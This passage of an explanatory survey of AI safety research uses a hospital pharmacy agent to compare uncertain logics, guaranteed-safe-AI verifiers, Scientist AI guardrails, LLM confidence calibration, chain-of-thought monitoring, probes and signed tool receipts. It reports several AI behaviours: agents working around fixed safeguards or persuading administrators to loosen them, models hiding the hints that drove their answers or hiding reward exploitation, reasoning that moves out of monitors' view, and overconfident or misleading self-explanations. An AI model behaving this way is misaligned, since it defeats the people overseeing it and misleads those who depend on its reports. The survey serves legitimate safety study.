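Wang's view persists among NARS researchers. Xu, who credits Wang's guidance, wrote in 2026 that conflicting motivations from a system's design, its instructions and its own reasoning might eventually give it "distinctive purposes".

### Agents that rewrite themselves

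In Wang's design, the core of NARS, including its inference rules, stays fixed while the system runs. The system's goals can drift, but ordinary learning does not change the rule that decides when to act on them. Ben Goertzel expects advanced AI to sometimes rebuild even its own software and hardware. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he rejects four common ways of controlling such a system: making part of it unchangeable, adding guardrails, appointing another AI as its guardian, and having several AIs watch each other.

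Goertzel argues that a system with some fixed and some adaptable parts will often use the adaptable parts to work around the fixed ones. It could also persuade or bribe someone to change a part that it cannot change itself. For example, a pharmacy agent that cannot edit its cut-offs might convince an administrator that they are too strict. Other AIs would help prevent this only if their own goals were suitable. Goertzel offers these arguments, which are not experimental results, as reasons for a "strong feeling" about AI at or beyond human level. They do not show that a gate is useless for the more limited agents a hospital might use today.

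His alternative is to give the system metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change. One type is meant to keep the top-level goals stable, and another lets them change gradually. Goertzel relies on the contraction mapping theorem for stability. Suppose each round of self-modification reduces the distance between any two possible versions of the system to at most 80% of what it was. Two versions that start one unit apart are then at most 0.11 units apart after ten rounds. Under the theorem's conditions, repeated rounds lead every version to the same stable point, where further modification changes nothing.

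A stable system can still be unsafe. Every starting version reaches the same endpoint, so the endpoint depends on the rule for self-modification and not on the goals that the designers first installed. The designers would have to show that the rule leads to acceptable goals and that a real system satisfies the theorem's conditions. Goertzel uses a probabilistic version of the theorem, in which the system moves towards a stable pattern of behavior, and only sketches the proofs. He calls the approach "a bit fuzzy and slippery" and does not expect absolute guarantees from it.

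Gradual change gives people time to notice a problem, but does not limit how far the goals can eventually move. Mikeda and Goertzel's architecture includes a governor that blends the agent's old motivational state with a new target. If each cycle combines 90% of the old state with 10% of a fixed target, the agent moves 90% of the way to the target in 22 cycles. A conversational agent could go through that many cycles in a single long conversation. Some researchers would avoid the problem by building a system that only makes predictions and has no goals of its own.

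## Can an explicit, uncertain world model support safety guarantees?

To prove that the pharmacy agent never releases a drug while a report of serious harm is unresolved, engineers would need to describe the agent's software but would not need any information about patients. To prove that the agent will seriously harm fewer than one patient in 1,000, they would also have to describe what drugs do to people. This requires a world model, the part of a system that predicts what will happen, including the effects of the system's own actions.

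*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for developers of advanced AI to provide guarantees about outcomes in the world. Dalrymple worked at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which has funded research on this approach through its Safeguarded AI program. Coauthor Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning researcher, is developing a related design in which a system without goals of its own estimates how likely an action is to cause harm.

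### World model, specification and verifier

In this proposal, a guaranteed safe system needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. For the pharmacy, the specification might require that a released drug have less than a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm within 30 days. A verifier then checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The result can be a formal proof, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computing time.

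People need to understand the world model and the specification, because these contain the assumptions that a regulator might want to challenge. They don't need to understand the agent, which can be an opaque neural network, because the verifier can check each proposed action however the agent arrived at it. They don't need to understand the proof either, since a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

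Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for having a theory, but patients are much harder to model than steel.

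A belief store could supply part of a world model, though some uncertain logics suit this purpose better than others. NAL's expectations can be inconsistent with each other, so a verifier could not derive a limit on harm from them. A limit based on PLN's strengths could be wrong if the independence assumption fails. ProbLog is closer to what the proposal needs, because its answers are probabilities over possible worlds. Dalrymple and colleagues favor probabilistic programming, a broader family of such languages, and suggest that language models could write the world models for experts to audit.

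### When rival models disagree

The evidence often fits more than one world model. In the following example, the hospital has three models of how a drug leaves the body, and Maria has damaged kidneys. The agent can release the drug now or wait for a test, which is also risky because it delays her treatment. Each model's weight is the probability that it is right.

| Model | Weight | Risk of serious harm if released now | Risk of serious harm if she waits |
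|---|---|---|---|
| The liver removes the drug | 0.70 | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| The kidneys remove some of it | 0.25 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| It builds up in damaged kidneys | 0.05 | 20% | 1.5% |
| Weighted average | | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Worst case | | 20% | 1.5% |

An agent that uses the weighted average will release the drug, since 1.2% is lower than 1.5%, while one that uses the worst case will wait. If the hospital blocks any action with a risk above 2%, the release is allowed only under the average. An agent that used only the most probable model would put the risk at 0.1%, about a twelfth of the average. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that ordinary training can produce such overconfidence, because a network that puts all its belief in one good explanation scores as well as one that keeps several.

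The two rules also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose 20 patients with Maria's condition take the drug without serious harm. Under the third model, the chance of this was only about 1%, so the model's weight falls from 5% to 0.06%, and the average risk falls to 0.2%. The worst case remains 20% as long as the third model is on the list. If the first patient had instead been seriously harmed, the third model's weight would have risen to 84% and the average risk to 17%, and both rules would have blocked the release.

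A worst-case rule therefore needs a way to drop models, or a single far-fetched one could block every action. The hospital could ignore models with a weight below 1%, which would bring the worst case down to 0.5% after the 20 safe patients. But then the rule also depends on the weights, which are partly a matter of choice. In Bengio and colleagues' approach, a model's weight is proportional to how well it predicts the data multiplied by a prior that favors simplicity. Each extra bit needed to describe a model halves its prior, so the choice of language for describing models affects the result.

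Dalrymple and colleagues allow both rules. Averaging makes sense where people can assign reasonable probabilities. For human behavior, they suggest that the world model could list possible behaviors without assigning them probabilities, and that the verifier should check the specification against each one. The pharmacy might average over models of the drug but require safety whether or not Maria takes it with food. Fewer actions will pass the check as the set of behaviors grows.

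Neither rule helps if the correct model is missing from the candidates. If the drug is dangerous only when combined with another drug Maria takes, and none of the three models includes this interaction, both rules can approve a fatal dose. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. One cannot be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. They would include every existing scientific theory among the candidates, but this helps only if the correct theory has already been proposed.

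### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, a design by Bengio and colleagues, is meant to explain the world without trying to change it. They argue that the dangers they fear arise only when an AI combines intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, tries to remove the goals, and limits the system's actions to answering questions with probabilities. One part of the system proposes causal theories, and another, the inference machine, averages over them to estimate how likely an answer is.

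Scientist AI could then act as a guardrail for an agent that does have goals. When the agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action violates at least one plausible interpretation of the safety rules, and the guardrail blocks the action if that probability is above a set limit. Suppose a drug has a 0.1% chance of killing a patient and a 9% chance of causing a severe rash. If "harm" might mean only death or might also include severe rashes, the probability of violating at least one interpretation is about 9%. The guardrail would therefore not rely on Source A's narrow definition of harm alone.

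Like NARS and PLN, Scientist AI attaches explicit numbers to readable statements, but it computes them with a neural network instead of fixed formulas. Bengio and colleagues chose a network because exact calculation is too slow. Calculating the exact probability that it rained, given that the grass is wet, requires considering snow, sprinklers and every other possible cause. Training a network does most of this computation in advance, so the system can answer each question quickly.

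The disadvantage is that nobody can check the result by hand. A pharmacist can redo one of NAL's deductions on a calculator. If Scientist AI put the risk to Maria at 3%, the pharmacist could ask for the theories behind the estimate but could not recalculate it from them. Bengio and colleagues expect that the network's answers will often be more precise than its explanations and that a full interpretation will usually be unavailable.

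Correcting the system would also be harder than correcting a belief store. If the system had learned from source B's report, the hospital would have to retrain it or state in each question that source B invented its cases.

The output also lacks NAL's second number. Scientist AI is supposed to express ignorance through probabilities far from 0 and 1, but these do not show how much evidence there is. Bengio and colleagues propose intervals around the probabilities to show the possible error from limited computing power. They expect more computation to shrink this error, but it would not fill gaps in the data.

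### Separating claims from facts

A system that learns from human text may learn to repeat what people say, whether or not it is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes rewriting the training data. "The drug is safe" in a manufacturer's leaflet would become "the manufacturer wrote that the drug is safe", with the source and date attached. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would enter the data as facts.

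The system would then treat "the drug is safe" as one possible reason the manufacturer wrote it, alongside others such as wanting to sell the drug. Scientist AI would thus use provenance to estimate how likely a claim is to be true, based on the circumstances in which people make such claims. It might learn, for instance, that publications often agree because they copied a claim from the same study. NARS does not use provenance this way, so someone has to decide how much evidence each input provides.

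Bengio and colleagues specify what this rewriting must achieve but give no finished method for it. The method would have to sort huge amounts of text correctly, because any claim it mistook for a measurement would enter the data as a fact. The system also has to learn to judge whether a statement such as "the drug is safe" is true in fields where nearly all the data consists of people's claims. The researchers assume that it can, because a true statement often explains many different claims at once, but they say that experiments would have to confirm this.

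### The 2026 safety case

The same paper argues that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals as long as the training process is "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Developers would break this rule if they released several versions and kept the one whose users were happiest, because that would favor predictors that influence users. Under the rule, they compare versions only on a fixed set of data.

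The main theorem is an inequality. In simplified notation, it reads

`P(dangerous) ≤ C × R`

All possible predictors are sorted into bands by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase the share within a band. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000.

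Those figures are illustrative, and the guarantee depends on the real values of C and R. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a predictor would have to underestimate risk in a coordinated way, over many questions, to cause the kind of harm they have in mind. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. But training could still favor dangerous predictors by accident, if some property that improves the training score happens to be common among them. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and mentions experiments that could test them.

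The theorem does not cover accidental errors, which can cause harm without any coordination. In a pharmacy, for example, a single wrong answer about a drug interaction can kill someone. The paper also measures danger by the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign from the available data. If the data contain no sign of a drug's side effect, even a predictor that matches this ideal perfectly will miss it.

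The guardrail in this version compares the risk of harm if the system gives its answer with the risk if it does not answer. It withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not, and a limit of 1 on the natural-log scale allows them to rise by a factor of up to about 2.7. The guardrail would then withhold an answer that raised the risk from one in a million to three in a million, but release one that raised it from 20% to 40%. A hospital that used this rule would also need a limit on the total risk.

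### What LawZero has produced

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million in philanthropic funding, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*. Its immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, as The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale.

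In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed papers but no released model or guardrail. In one paper, researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing language models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while they processed a particular sentence, and the models could easily identify which sentence it was. This result is relevant to whether a model can detect that it is being trained, but it does not test Scientist AI. The central claims about Scientist AI, that its predictor would be well calibrated and that its guardrail would stop dangerous actions, still need evidence from a working system.

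### What a proof cannot cover

In a 2012 exchange with Muehlhauser, Pei Wang argued that building logic or probability theory into an AI would not make its safety provable, because "what we are after are empirical conclusions, not theorems". A theorem follows from its axioms, but the claim that a drug will not harm Maria is a prediction about the world, which can turn out to be false even when strong evidence supports it.

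Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a proof holds only relative to a world model, and they suggest including the model's possible errors in the guarantee. Suppose the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If a proof shows that the agent is safe for n steps according to the model, the agent will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

`(1 − ε)ⁿ`

With an error rate ε of one in 1,000, this guarantees at least a 90% chance of safety over 100 decisions but only 37% over 1,000. Guaranteeing 99% over 1,000 decisions requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. The true safety record could be much better, since many errors in the model would not lead to harm. But a large pharmacy makes 1,000 decisions within days. Someone also has to establish ε by observation, so Wang's objection still applies to it.

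Medicine is an especially hard case. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on what human cells are like, which researchers have to learn from data. One of the paper's examples is a medical diagnosis agent whose world model describes the human body and outside causes of disease. No existing model of this kind is detailed enough to predict every serious side effect.

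The paper responds to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But an AI could carry out a harmful plan by understanding only the parts of the world that the plan involves, whereas a verifier has to cover every way that harm could occur. The AI's model might also exist only in its weights, where no verifier could use it.

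Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them visible. That is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to an implicit one, but it does not justify calling the result "guaranteed", a word that a hospital manager could easily take to mean that the drugs are safe.

Verifying the AI itself is difficult too. Chiatti and colleagues, who support neurosymbolic methods, write that guarantees for neural networks often depend on simplified assumptions or a great deal of computation. Checking each output avoids some of this work. The hospital could also verify the agent for only a day at a time and monitor whether patients respond as the world model predicts. A backup system could take over if they don't. Such monitoring works best when errors show up early and do little damage, so it would not protect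 the first patient who receives a fatal combination.

### Specifying harm

A correct proof can also be useless because it proves the wrong thing. "Harm" has no agreed boundary, so engineers often replace it with something they can measure, such as hospital admissions within 30 days. An agent could satisfy this specification by choosing drugs whose side effects appear after day 30. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people or machines aim for it.

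Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a neural network could learn what "harm" means from examples and then serve as a neural predicate in a logical specification. The verifier could then prove that the agent avoids whatever the network labels as harm. But the network might have learned a different concept that fits the same examples, as with the car that confuses pedestrians with red lights, and the proof would not reveal this.

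They reply that other approaches to AI safety also need some definition of what the system should do. They expect better AI to help, for instance by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict. They recommend starting with problems where the specification is simple, such as building a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. For a pharmacy, "never release more than the maximum dose on the label" is much easier to prove than "never cause harm", and it would still prevent some deaths.

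### When people use a predictor as an agent

Even if Scientist AI has no goals, a user can give it one by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next to achieve some aim, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. Bengio and colleagues described this loop in 2025 and proposed using another copy of Scientist AI to check the answers for danger. Their 2026 theorem does not cover agents built on the predictor, so these agents, which are its most commercially attractive use, would need their own safety case.

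A predictor can also affect the world just by answering. Suppose it forecasts whether a drug will run out next week. If it publishes a 90% chance, pharmacies stock up and the drug probably does run out. If it publishes 5%, nobody reacts and supplies last. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which to give, and a system with a hidden preference could choose between them on that basis.

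One remedy is to ask the predictor for the probability assuming nobody will see its answer. There is then only one correct answer, but it may become inaccurate once people read it. In the 2026 design, separate, auditable code chooses between self-fulfilling forecasts using stated criteria, such as which one is safer. The choice still affects the world, but people can see what made it and why.

Using one copy of Scientist AI to guard another adds less protection than an independent safeguard would. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 100, and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. But copies of the same network trained on the same data are likely to make the same mistakes, so together they could still miss close to one in 100.

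Bengio and colleagues also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, so that the agent cannot easily get around it. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the leading AI companies. In the short term, the 2025 plan is to fine-tune an existing language model as the guardrail, training it to estimate risks and give short explanations. The guardrail's safety would then depend on how far the model's probability estimates and explanations can be trusted.

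## Can deep learning provide stated confidence and traceable reasons by itself?

A hospital pharmacist can ask a language model whether a drug is safe and get an answer with a stated confidence of 90%, written reasons and a citation to the leaflet the model used. If answers given with 90% confidence were right 90% of the time, and the written reasons were what produced them, the hospital would have much of what a belief store offers without translating anything into logic.

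### Reading confidence from a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.68. Long answers get low products whether or not they are true, so researchers often use the geometric mean, which is 0.88 here. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) warns that such choices affect the measured confidence. The probability also applies to one particular wording of an answer. If a model splits a probability of 0.9 evenly between "safe" and "not harmful", each wording gets 0.45.

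Developers can instead ask the model to state its confidence. This works even with commercial models whose token probabilities outsiders cannot see. But a stated confidence such as "80% sure" is itself generated text and may not match the token probabilities.

A third method is to ask the same question several times. If eight of ten answers are "safe", the confidence is 0.8. This takes ten times as much computing, and a mistake that the model makes every time gets a confidence of 1.0.

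Conformal prediction turns any of these scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed hit rate. Suppose the hospital has 99 past multiple-choice questions with verified answers. For each question, it records the probability the model gave to the right answer. It then finds the tenth lowest of these probabilities, say 0.15. For a new question, it keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. If new questions are of the same kind as the old ones, the set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated model, though the sets may then be too large to be useful. The guaranteed rate is also only an average over all questions, so the hit rate could be 95% for common drugs and 60% for rare ones.

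None of these methods shows how much evidence an answer rests on, which NAL's second number does. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge, and note that standard calibration measures treat the two alike. A developer could ask the model how many cases it is relying on, but someone would have to check that number too.

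### How stated confidence compares with results

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions that they had kept private. Some required exact recall, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, and some were practically unanswerable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Stating 90% costs 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

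Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst scored 0.367. One volunteer is too few for a firm comparison with people, and the score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Still, the best models clearly had some ability to tell their correct answers from their incorrect ones.

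Other tests in 2026 also found overconfidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or more, so a hospital that required 90% confidence would have accepted nearly all of them. Its stated confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% were right, so it made roughly nine times as many errors as its stated confidence implied. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean evidence and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

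The largest gap between stated confidence and results comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After the researchers removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's stated chances implied about 54 solutions, but it found 9.

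| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every problem. But in random pairs of one problem it solved and one it failed to solve, it had given the solved problem the higher probability 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Its confidence was therefore useful for deciding which problems to try first. The setup probably exaggerates the model's general overconfidence, because a list of problems that a model rates highly will include many it has overrated.

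If a model's confidence scores rank its answers well, a program can correct the scores themselves. For example, if answers marked 80% turn out right 40% of the time, the program can replace 80% with 40%. This requires enough similar questions with known outcomes, which a hospital has for common drugs but not for rare ones. Developers publish little that would help with this correction. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

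### How training changes calibration

A model that has only learned to predict text is reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that later training to follow instructions and satisfy human raters harms calibration, even when accuracy improves. Studies reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that the stated confidence of models with this later training can be better calibrated than their output probabilities, but still tends to be too high. Most benchmarks add to the problem by giving "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

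Reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the model earns a reward whenever a program confirms its final answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) show in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* why this encourages overconfidence. The reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct response, and this certainty carries over to questions it gets wrong. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B this way, its average confidence on one set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

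Across five sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 46% to 57%, and the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.435 to 0.372. The rise in accuracy could by itself have narrowed the gap, without any improvement in the stated confidence. The chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 61% to 53%, close to the 50% expected if confidence were random.

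To address this, Ma and colleagues reward the answer and the stated confidence separately. The model attempts each question eight times, and its confidence target for each attempt combines its success rate on the question with the result of that attempt. If it succeeds six times, its success rate is 75%, so with equal weights the target is 87.5% for a right attempt and 37.5% for a wrong one. This reduced the gap to 0.128, with an accuracy of 61%. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) suggests that such training works because the pretrained model already contains a signal of its uncertainty, and the training improves how it puts that signal into words.

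Rewarding models for calibration doesn't always work. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models kept stating confidence values within a narrow range. Their success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier one, but their stated confidence was only 9.7% lower. Teaching the models to use varied confidence values before reinforcement learning improved all five methods the paper tested. All these methods need questions with known answers, which are plentiful in mathematics but slower to get in a hospital, where it may take weeks to learn whether a drug caused harm.

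### Do written reasons show what drove the answer?

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. The chain resembles the trace of a logic program, but the model could have reached its answer some other way.

Researchers can test this by adding something that could change a model's answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a hint towards a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favored that answer, and another was that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases, ranging from 40% for the worst model to 90% for the best. Model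 size made little difference to this rate.

The models acknowledged 79% of hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but 54% of those attributed to the professor and 36% of those that referred to the models' own earlier answer. In the pharmacy, a model might therefore approve a drug because a senior doctor had praised it, but give only kidney function as its reason.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young later found 75% for DeepSeek-R1, but used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Using a different automated judge raised Young's overall figure from 70% to 83%. Some researchers also dispute the method. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply that a chain can be faithful without mentioning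 the hint.

Mentions of the hint appeared in about 88% of the models' reasoning chains but only 29% of their final answers, by a rougher, keyword-based count. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of chains and no final answers. Hospital pharmacists who see only the final answer would miss most of these mentions.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's written reasoning steps affect its answer. They took correct chains of reasoning from small models, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On grade-school mathematics, Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) usually ignored the altered step and gave a wrong answer only 4% of the time. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it gave a wrong answer 41% of the time. The written steps affect the answer more when the model cannot solve the problem without them.

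Jia and Mu argue that the chain carries no signal for a monitor on easy tasks, and that on hard ones errors spread before a monitor can intervene. The second claim is too pessimistic for an agent that must wait for approval, because a monitor can read the whole chain before the agent releases a drug. But the monitor should not give every step equal weight. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the chain ends, and that later steps leave its probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened chains by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance, so a reassuring double-check near the end may have played no part in the decision.

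### Monitoring may become harder

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the chance to read a model's reasoning "new and fragile", since a model might stop needing to write its reasoning down or might learn to control what the text reveals. They recommended investing in monitoring this reasoning alongside other safety methods, while accepting that some misbehavior would go unnoticed.

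In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gave some reassurance on the second danger. But in September, Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improve reasoning without a written chain, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can catch a model, but the researchers expect monitoring through the chain to become harder as models grow more capable.

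The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, sees a similar trend across the field. Monitoring an agent usually means having another model review its actions and reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. A hospital that relies on readable reasoning would have to test with every new model whether that reasoning can still be used for monitoring.

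### Looking inside the network

If the text is unreliable, researchers can examine the network's internal activity instead. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from that activity. To build one, researchers might record the activity while a model reads a thousand statements known to be true or false, then train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Jia and Mu cite earlier work finding that a simple linear probe can do this.

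A probe can also detect something other than what its builders intended. Jia and Mu trained one to predict whether a model would ignore, correct or follow an inserted error. Its accuracy was 99.9% with their crude labels, but fell to 75% when they replaced those with better ones. The first probe had partly learned a pattern in the crude labels. A truth probe has the same weakness as the reporter in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, because "true" and "people think it is true" look alike on statements that people can check.

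A successful probe shows that the network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the network's activity along the direction the probe found. In 11,556 attempts with a single direction, Jia and Mu never changed how the model treated an inserted error. With eight directions at the strongest setting, they changed the result in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error. Deleting a line from a belief store gives an operator far more reliable control.

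Researchers use circuit tracing to try to recover the computation behind a model's answer. They approximate parts of the network with components that each respond to a recognizable feature, then map which features influenced which. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found one path that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When the model was asked how it had done this, its explanation was the school method of carrying the one, which was plausible but was not how it had computed the answer.

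Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism. Jia and Mu describe the method as more conclusive than tests of behavior but labor-intensive and limited to individual examples. It could help investigators after a serious error, but pharmacists could not use it for every prescription.

### Signed records of tool calls

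Claims about documents and databases can be checked without looking inside the model. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, in which an ordinary program runs each tool call the language model requests. The program writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, key facts from the output, and digital fingerprints of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model cannot forge one.

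The model then labels each claim in its answer by origin, such as direct tool output, inference, an outside source or a search that found nothing. These categories come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. A checker compares the claims with the receipts. If the model reports that a drug registry lists no interactions and the receipt shows two results, the checker flags the claim.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 scripted responses, of which 1,200 contained a planted error.

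| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as direct output | 82.3% |
| Source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six error types were equally common and their detection rates average 87%. NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of clean responses and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Asking the model twice and comparing the answers caught 45% of the errors and wrongly flagged 12% of clean responses. Claims that NabaOS marked as fully verified were correct 98.7% of the time.

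Planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones, as Basu acknowledges. The signature also covers less than the paper claims, because its formula leaves out the number of results and the extracted facts. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change a result count from 2 to 0 without invalidating the signature. Comparing the receipt with the original output would reveal the change.

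A receipt does not show that its content is true. The checker also does not test whether the agent's conclusions follow from the evidence, a task that an uncertain logic does well.

### Language models compared with an uncertain logic

| | Uncertain logic with a belief store | Language model with stated confidence, written reasons and receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only what someone has turned into formal statements | Almost any question in ordinary language |
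| Faithfulness to the cause of the output | Exact from the premises onward | Uncertain for written reasons; good for what a tool returned |
| Ease of editing | Delete a statement and recompute | Easy for documents, hard for facts in the weights |
| Resistance to training that rewards looking good | Fixed formulas, but a language model may choose the premises | Good for receipts, weak for written reasons |

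Language models have a clear advantage in coverage. A pharmacist can ask one about an unusual rash that nobody has described in Narsese and get an answer with a percentage confidence. Supporters of logic can reply that an agent should refuse to act on a belief without recorded evidence. In Basu's test, claims without tool evidence were correct 71% of the time, which is good enough for a suggestion but not for releasing a drug.

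NAL's trace is faithful because it is the calculation that produced the stated confidence, whereas a chain of thought may leave out the real cause of an answer. Supporters of deep learning can reply that in a hybrid agent the trace starts only after a language model has picked the premises, so it doesn't show why the model picked them.

How well developers can edit a fact depends on where it is stored. Holmov and colleagues found that changing a fact in the weights may only suppress the original. Developers can instead keep drug information out of the weights as far as possible and have the model look it up in documents, which a pharmacist can correct or delete. These documents are close to a belief store written in ordinary language, but they lack fixed rules for working out what else must change after an edit. In Park and colleagues' tests, language models often changed a conclusion that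 should have stayed the same after information was withdrawn.

If developers rewarded a language model agent whenever a pharmacist approved its request, the model could learn to write more persuasive reasons and state higher percentages. Young cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they disclosed this less than 2% of the time. Adding a logic would not remove the incentive, since the model could learn to pass on only favorable premises. But the model would have to attach a source to each premise, and a pharmacist could then notice that source B was missing.

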